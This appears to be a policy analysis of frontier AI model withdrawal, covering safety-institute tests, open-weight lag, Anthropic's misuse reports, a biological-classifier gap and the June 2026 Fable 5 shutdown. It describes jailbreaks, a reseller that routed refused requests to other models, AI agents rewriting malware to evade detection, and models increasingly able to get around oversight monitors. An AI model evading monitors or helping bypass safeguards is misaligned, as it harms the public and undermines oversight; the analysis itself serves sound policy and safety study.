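UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Anthropic's August risk rating depended heavily on its models being unable to get around oversight without leaving traces. The new results don't refute that claim about the July models, because they come from a later model in an artificially weak sandbox, but they make the same claim harder to make about the next models.

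### What people would still have if hosted models disappeared

The value of withdrawing a closed model depends on what an attacker could use instead. The institutes measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the newest closed model that an open-weight model can match, then counting the months between the two releases.

CAISI has tracked Chinese open-weight models in particular. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but less capable than the leading American models. The table lists the lags that the two institutes have measured since.

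| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Closed model it matched | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | None named | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | UK AISI |
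| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months | UK AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Long simulated attacks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months | UK AISI |

The figure for DeepSeek's overall ability comes from CAISI. The figures for GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, come from CAISI (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lag in hacking has shrunk; it was six to ten months through most of 2025.

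Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability at a given time. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's model before K3.1 Pro. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on it, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they chose on the target, on an average of 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

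However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. An attacker without a good jailbreak may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than the American models, even though it is less capable.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new, better-defended simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in June because of how it could be misused, but by December anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

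On general tests the lag may be shorter still. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that when K3.1 Pro was announced on 23 October, it outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then seven weeks old, on a widely used index of general ability. Such indexes probably make open-weight models look better than they are. In its 2025 overview, UK AISI found a lag of four months on the index compiled by the same firm, but up to eight months on METR's long tasks. It suspected that developers trailing the leaders tune their models more heavily for well-known tests.

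Cost won't deter many attackers. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These lags put a limit on what withdrawal can achieve. In the invented example used earlier, a model with failed safeguards and no rivals led to 0.2 extra attacks a year. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after five months, withdrawing the closed one averts at most

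0.2 × 5/12 ≈ 0.08 attacks

in total, however long the company keeps it offline. Those months may still be valuable. UK AISI describes them as time for defenders to prepare, and defenders can prepare best if they have the strongest closed models while attackers don't. That favours limiting who may use a model's hacking skills over taking the model away from everyone. Ordinary users would also lose less than one might think, since they could fall back on something about as good as the best closed models of some months before.

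Apart from the comparisons of general ability, these lags all concern hacking, and UK AISI warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other abilities. Neither institute has published a comparable lag for biology, the field in which withdrawal would matter most. CAISI did find that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did, but attackers can get around an open-weight model's safeguards anyway. A public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology would be more useful for deciding whether withdrawing a closed model is worthwhile than another test showing that the closed model is very capable.

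### The dispute over access in September 2026

UK AISI depends on developers for early access to closed models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British institute reportedly did not get these models either. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to withhold them from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying that these were American companies, and called it "our policy with every new frontier model".

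A government may reasonably want to see its own companies' models first, but when a launch is days away, another country's institute can end up testing a model that is already in public use. The missed checks may also be the ones the model most needed. Outside reviewers had complained that nobody independent checked Anthropic's biological finding on Mythos 5.1 before release, and biology is one of UK AISI's main fields.

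The interruption was temporary, since the institute's December results include the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But it shows how fragile the system of outside testing is, because a request from another government was apparently enough to suspend testing for two of the most important developers.

### Has an institute ever recommended withdrawal?

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has publicly recommended that a developer withdraw a model, though they may have said more in private. Before publishing its first overview, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI has also contributed to a decision about a deployed model by checking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in connection with the June 2026 shutdown.

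The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, doesn't call for withdrawal either. Its second edition, published in February 2026, describes how several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. The experts favour several layers of protection, since any one layer can fail, and warn that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. They leave the choice of policy to governments.

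The institutes' silence on withdrawal is weak evidence that the models are safe enough to keep in use. Recommending withdrawal isn't their job, and an institute that publicly told a company to shut down its main product might find it harder to get early access to the next model. When UK AISI breaks a safeguard, it works with the developer to repair it, which is usually a better remedy than withdrawal if the repair comes quickly.

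The institutes could help others decide whether to withdraw a model by publishing, for each named model, roughly how long an expert needed to defeat its safeguards and which open-weight model comes closest to it in biology and in hacking. UK AISI already measures the time needed to defeat safeguards, and both institutes already compare models with open-weight ones on hacking. Naming a weakly protected model might attract attackers, but the institute could first give the developer time to fix the weakness, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

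## Misuse and safeguard failures seen after release

Developers' reports on the accounts they have closed show part of what people have actually done with models, while tests show what they could do. The fullest is Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, propaganda and biological research.

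Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they give little idea of how common misuse is. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure doesn't help much either, because Anthropic can ban users merely for using Claude in a country where the company doesn't offer it.

### Hacking

The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking with the stronger Fable and Mythos models, partly because only selected partners could use Mythos and Fable 5 had extra classifiers. Attackers had also had little time with Fable 5, which had been available for less than three months by the end of August. A rule that withdrew only the most capable models would not have covered the models used in any of these cases.

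One group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI to research targets, register web addresses, send deceptive emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it passed unnoticed. Attackers used to have to rework a tool themselves each time defenders learned to recognise it, and this automation removes much of that work. People still chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions.

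Anthropic also disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. In one case, they used a single stolen access token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also stole victims' keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting users does little to prevent the use of stolen keys, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer.

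Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an expert judgement, with no comparison group of hackers working without AI, but the speed of the attacks makes it plausible. OpenAI, which publishes similar reports, still found in October 2025 that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In autumn 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the FBI both warned about attacks by people using AI agents. Such warnings are relevant to withdrawing a particular model only if investigators can tell which model the attackers used, and victims usually cannot see which one it was.

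The harm in these cases is better documented than any harm from biological weapons, and it came from commercially available models. But withdrawing those models would have delayed the harm only briefly. UK AISI found that open-weight models matched two of Anthropic's Opus models on short hacking tasks within four or five months, and anyone can download supporting software that automates the steps of an attack.

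### Biological research

Anthropic describes five biological cases and believes no company had published such evidence before. All five involved working scientists, most with links to state or military programmes. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

| Work | Help from Claude | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | None with the grant application; later, editing of research papers and similar material | Blocked the application |
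| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | A complete grant application from Opus 5 in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Development of both | Allowed most of it |
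| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Computer design work and progress reports | Allowed most of it |

WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, has a more reassuring headline than its five cases justify. Anthropic closed accounts in all five, but its classifiers stopped little or nothing in the last three. This was by design, since Anthropic built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons. It closed the accounts in the two toxin cases because the users broke its rules on where people may use Claude.

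A better classifier would probably not solve this, because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the requests may look identical. Even the scientist may not know the purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The company concludes that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is to limit them to vetted users. This is a good argument for restriction, because a provider that knows who is asking and where they work can learn things it could not learn from the request alone.

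The bird flu case is the most useful for judging withdrawal. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help from the weaker models, far less than a stronger one would have given, so the restriction reduced the uplift without anyone withdrawing a model. Retiring Sonnet 4 achieved little because the researcher switched to Haiku 4.5, a similar Anthropic model with equally light protections.

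The five cases show that researchers in sensitive programmes are willing to use false identities and foreign servers to reach American models. Anthropic does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, and they do not show that Claude brought anyone close to a weapon. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

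### Closed, resold and open models

The chikungunya application came through a platform that resold AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service under which nobody kept the content of conversations. Its developer added a fallback, so requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model. A later version sent biology questions straight to more permissive models and had an automated check that failed if a question Claude normally rejects reached Claude.

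The platform already had a replacement ready for the questions Claude refused, which is direct evidence of how attackers might respond to withdrawal. Withdrawing Claude would therefore have changed little for the platform's most dangerous requests, though the quality of the replacement's answers is unknown. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Bans make misuse harder, but they are more likely to delay an organised reseller than to stop it.

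Misuse of open-weight models is much harder to count. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, no company sees the conversation, so it won't appear in any threat report. Closed models will therefore look worse in the public record even if attackers use both kinds equally, and comparing published case counts can't show which kind does more harm.

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of covertly distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers, since February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot, the maker of the open-weight Kimi models. It also says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the answers as Kimi's, so some people who thought they were using Kimi were using Claude. Anthropic competes with these developers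 and has a commercial interest in stopping them.

If the distillation accusations are right, a closed model can make open models more dangerous by passing on its abilities without its safeguards. Withdrawing the closed model would stop further copying but leave existing copies in use. Withholding a model from the public works better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the public could use.

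### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In the largest known failure of Anthropic's biological safeguards, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The failure did not involve a jailbreak. Outside vendors supply these contractors, who talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback on the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, most could hold open conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

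The cause was a software setting intended for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged. The usual logs would have shown no alarms, just as if every conversation had been harmless. Someone could discover the problem only by checking that the classifiers were running or by reading the raw conversations. Anthropic had not treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, so the report gave nobody a reason to check. Anthropic later corrected the report's rating.

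The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors could not have screened out even the novices covered by its CB-1 threshold. Before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at a vendor as a red-teamer, a person paid to try to get dangerous answers from a model.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biology in everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could serve good or bad ends, but no clearly concerning misuse.

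The review was sensible, but its weakest point is the red-teaming group, where an attacker would have had the best cover. Suppose that five of those 378 transcripts came from someone with bad intentions. The chance that a random sample of 30 would miss all five is

(348/378) × (347/377) × (346/376) × (345/375) × (344/374) ≈ 66%.

Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people some days, which seems little effort after a failure of this size. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise disguised dangerous questions.

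Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger, partly because most conversations were short and a weapons project needs weeks of help. Mowshowitz doubts that long conversations are always necessary, since a group might be stuck on a single step that one good answer could solve. His objection is stronger for trained teams than for novices, who need help with almost everything.

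Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is the right lesson. A gap that lasts eleven months is evidence about the checks that should have caught it. Say that someone initially saw a 10% chance that the company's checks were poor. Poor checks would let such a gap last this long 80% of the time, and good checks 10% of the time. After learning that the gap lasted, the chance that the checks are poor is

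(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why finding one failure should make people expect others. Jailbreak tests would not find such failures, because they measure how well classifiers work where they are running. The estimated leak in any calculation about withdrawal should therefore also include traffic that bypasses the classifiers. Anthropic said it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check their own systems for the same gap. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable.

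### Contractors reach Mythos Preview

Contractors also gained access to a model that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at its data vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. Access was available through this route for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not obtain the model weights or customers' data.

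The press had reported what was probably the same incident. Citing Bloomberg, Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says a handful of people in a private online forum reached the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. The two weeks between the announcement and Bloomberg's story match the period in Anthropic's account.

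The access restrictions failed, but this gives no reason to prefer withdrawal, because the model was never on public sale. It does show that a list of approved partners offers little protection if someone outside the list can reach the model on the first day. Anthropic was fortunate that the intruders seem to have been acting out of curiosity and that somebody reported them.

### What a clean record can show

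Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty biological attack to a frontier model since Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Some simple mathematics shows how much reassurance this gives. If such attacks happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−rT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/T.

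The 19 months (1.58 years) from May 2025 to December 2026 give an upper limit of 3/1.58, or about 1.9 attacks a year. A rate of two or more a year is therefore unlikely, but few people had feared a rate that high. Ruling out the lower rates that matter for a decision would take far longer.

| Attacks a year | Source of the figure | Years without an attack needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Earlier invented example, safeguards fail and no other model helps | 15 |
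| 0.02 | The same, but safeguards stop 90% of the help | 150 |
| 0.004 | Earlier invented example, the further attacks that withdrawal prevents | 750 |
| 0.002 | Anthropic's high-end estimate for novel weapons | 1,500 |

Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic reached the last figure. Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced actor tries to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5–20% a decade. The high ends multiply to 1 in 500 a decade for each actor, so ten actors would give Anthropic's total of 1 in 50. Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low, especially for accidents. The clean record can't settle this because a rate a hundred times higher would fit it almost as well.

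The record is also only weak evidence about whether the safeguards are good or useless. The chance of 19 months without an attack is 73% at a rate of 0.2 attacks a year and 97% at 0.02. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 57%.

The limit of 1.9 also holds only if every attack would already have happened and been recognised. If a project takes a year from the first useful answer to the attack, only answers given in the first seven months of the period could have led to an attack by now, and the limit rises to about five a year. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak, and investigators who did identify an attack might never learn that a model had helped. If they would trace only half of all attacks to a model, the original limit doubles to 3.8.

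Attempts that fail are even easier to miss. Hacking campaigns and weapons projects can consist of requests that look harmless one at a time, so Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. It has caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or keys only by looking across many requests, ai.rud.is reports. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's main monitor checked just 0.2% of the type of internal traffic where its models' break-ins during hacking tests occurred.

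The record does support some narrower conclusions. Criminals and spies have used Claude to do serious damage by hacking, so limits on that use rest on observed harm as well as on test scores. The contractor gap also gives better evidence about the frequency of biological misuse than the absence of a catastrophe does, because tens of thousands of people had access without classifiers and Anthropic could search what they wrote. If the review would have caught every attempt, finding none among 50,000 people gives an upper limit of

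3 / 50,000 = 0.00006,

or about one person in 17,000. Contractors at work may behave better than the public, and the review may have missed some attempts. Even at face value, the limit would allow up to 1,800 such people among the 30 million users in the earlier example. That is far more than the 20 serious attempts a year assumed there, so even this unusually large body of evidence can't show whether that assumption is too low.

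## Deployed models that were taken offline

Anthropic closed the accounts behind the misuse it described in September 2026 but did not take any model out of service because of it. In June 2026, the company had shut down two models after a US government order, although nobody had reported an attack with either of them.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

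Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, first reported by the Washington Post. The government had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

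Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reports.

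Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

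The order restricted foreigners' access to the models but did not require a shutdown. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person worldwide, including its own foreign employees. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The officials who had asked for a total withdrawal a few hours earlier are unlikely to have been surprised.

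Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. It returned worldwide on 1 July, after about 18 days offline.

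The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which suggests that the government cared more about who was using the models than about the jailbreak.

### Two readings of the Amazon report

| Question | The government's position | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| What had the researchers found? | A jailbreak that opened up dangerous hacking abilities | A narrow way to get routine defensive work out of the model |
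| Could attackers get the same help elsewhere? | No other model had passed the bar set by Mythos | Weaker models found the same flaws |
| Who might benefit? | Military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern | Nobody, since the finding gave no help specific to Mythos |
| What should have followed? | An immediate fix, or removal of the model | Continued service while the company improved the safeguards |

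The researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws by framing the task in a way that its safeguards allowed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the results as a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It did not mention that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June, along with the results of its own tests. Those tests showed that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

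The comparison with Kimi K2.7 matters most because attackers could keep using that model whatever the government ordered. The tests are good evidence that other models could have given the researchers the same help as Fable 5. They are weaker evidence about what the technique could have given someone else, because the researchers used code with known flaws, some of them simple enough for much weaker models to find. An attacker might have tried the technique on software whose flaws only a Mythos-class model could detect. Anthropic says its safeguards aim to block searches for such flaws, but its published comparison does not cover whether the technique would have got past them.

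The government has published much less. In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for the assessment and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

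The government may have had secret evidence, but its public reasons fit the order poorly if the jailbreak was the problem. The order did not restrict Americans' access, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. It also covered Mythos 5, which lacked many of the safeguards that the researchers had bypassed and was available only to vetted partners. Concern about foreign organisations on Anthropic's partner list would better explain why the order exempted Americans and covered Mythos 5. But Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, and this concern would not explain why every ally had to lose access too.

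### What outsiders concluded

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and has advised the US government, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that she found the bypass simple but thought the model had done what defenders need it to do. She argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but her description of the report agrees with Anthropic's later, fuller account.

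Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good at these tasks". But Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview had shown a marked improvement. The better defence of Fable 5 is that the bypass had not given access to those abilities.

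CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, took no side on how serious the bypass was, but its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives two facts that make the order harder to understand. In April 2026 the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, yet the Commerce Department did not restrict that model. The institute had also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic reported this in the material it published with the model, but maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The government could therefore have known about weaknesses in both models' safeguards before Amazon called.

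CAISI gave the most useful judgement of the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and repaired versions and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and strong safeguards can still fail. But CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and its judgement covers the safeguards that were running when the order arrived, so it counts against any claim that they had collapsed.

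Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. The Commerce Department relied partly on a power over emerging technologies that it had held since a 2018 law but never used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules cover the release of a technology, while a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that rivals can distil a model from its answers, but the rules don't treat ordinary software as released just because an expert could reconstruct its source code. The order was easier to defend for foreign employees who work directly with the weights. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

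Supporters of a government power to stop dangerous models can reasonably object to how the administration used it. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner said limits on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted, but asked whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic motivated this one. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

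### What ended the shutdown

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris was wrong that nothing could stop the technique, but right that the fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June also lists three promises by Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic made more specific promises. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access so they can test the model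 and its safeguards before a broad release. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government research.

The promises probably mattered at least as much as the classifier. Anthropic had fixed a weakness that it considered harmless, while the government had gained an early look at future models. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models when he announced the end of the controls, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

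Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any compulsory licensing of models, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

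### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no common way to describe how bad the finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on the four measures from Anthropic's June proposal and add up the scores. They may then raise the level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but may not lower it.

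The last column of this table applies the draft to the Amazon finding. Its judgements are rough and based on the public descriptions.

| Measure | What it covers | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if weaker public models do the same |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | Several flaws, but one kind of task |
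| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Easy to prompt, though the researchers did some of the later work by hand |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Low at first, very high once the press described it |

Under the draft rules, a finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, the lowest level, without further scoring. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led to the shutdown belongs at that level.

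That result depends entirely on the first measure, capability gain. Someone who thinks the technique might have worked on harder software would give it a small positive score there, and the other three measures would then count. Two of them are fairly high. The shutdown raised one of these, since few attackers would have heard of the technique if the government had not drawn attention to it. A better version of the scale would require assessors to try a jailbreak on harder software before scoring its capability gain as zero.

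A jailbreak's severity depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, so its severity can fall over time without anyone repairing it, as freely available models catch up. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today rates CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

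Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a commentary by a security practitioner, calls the four measures a solid foundation but raises two objections. First, companies should not own the scale that rates their own products. Anthropic, for example, proposed the scale on the day the government lifted the controls, and the scale supports its side of the argument. Second, the draft does not account for where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. The commentator helped found a rival scoring project and so also has a stake, but both points are sound.

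CNAS proposes instead that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on several companies' models and rate it on four measures. These overlap with Anthropic's, but one is whether the technique still works on long tasks that a model carries out by itself, which partly answers the objection about agents. If this process had existed in June, the government would have learned within days whether Kimi K2.7 could do the same work.

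Neither proposal sets a level at which a model must come offline. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary countermeasures in place immediately. CNAS lists possible responses, ranging from a patch to identity checks to ending public access, but says only that higher risk warrants a stronger response. A scale that governments can use to decide about withdrawal would need to link levels of risk to specific responses.

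An achievable standard also has to allow for some jailbreaks. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible attack, according to Resilient Cyber. If officials did insist on safeguards that nobody could bypass, no developer could have met that requirement.

### What the shutdown cost and what it averted

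Anthropic wrote that the government had forced the recall of Fable 5, a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Most of them probably lost little. The model had been out for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

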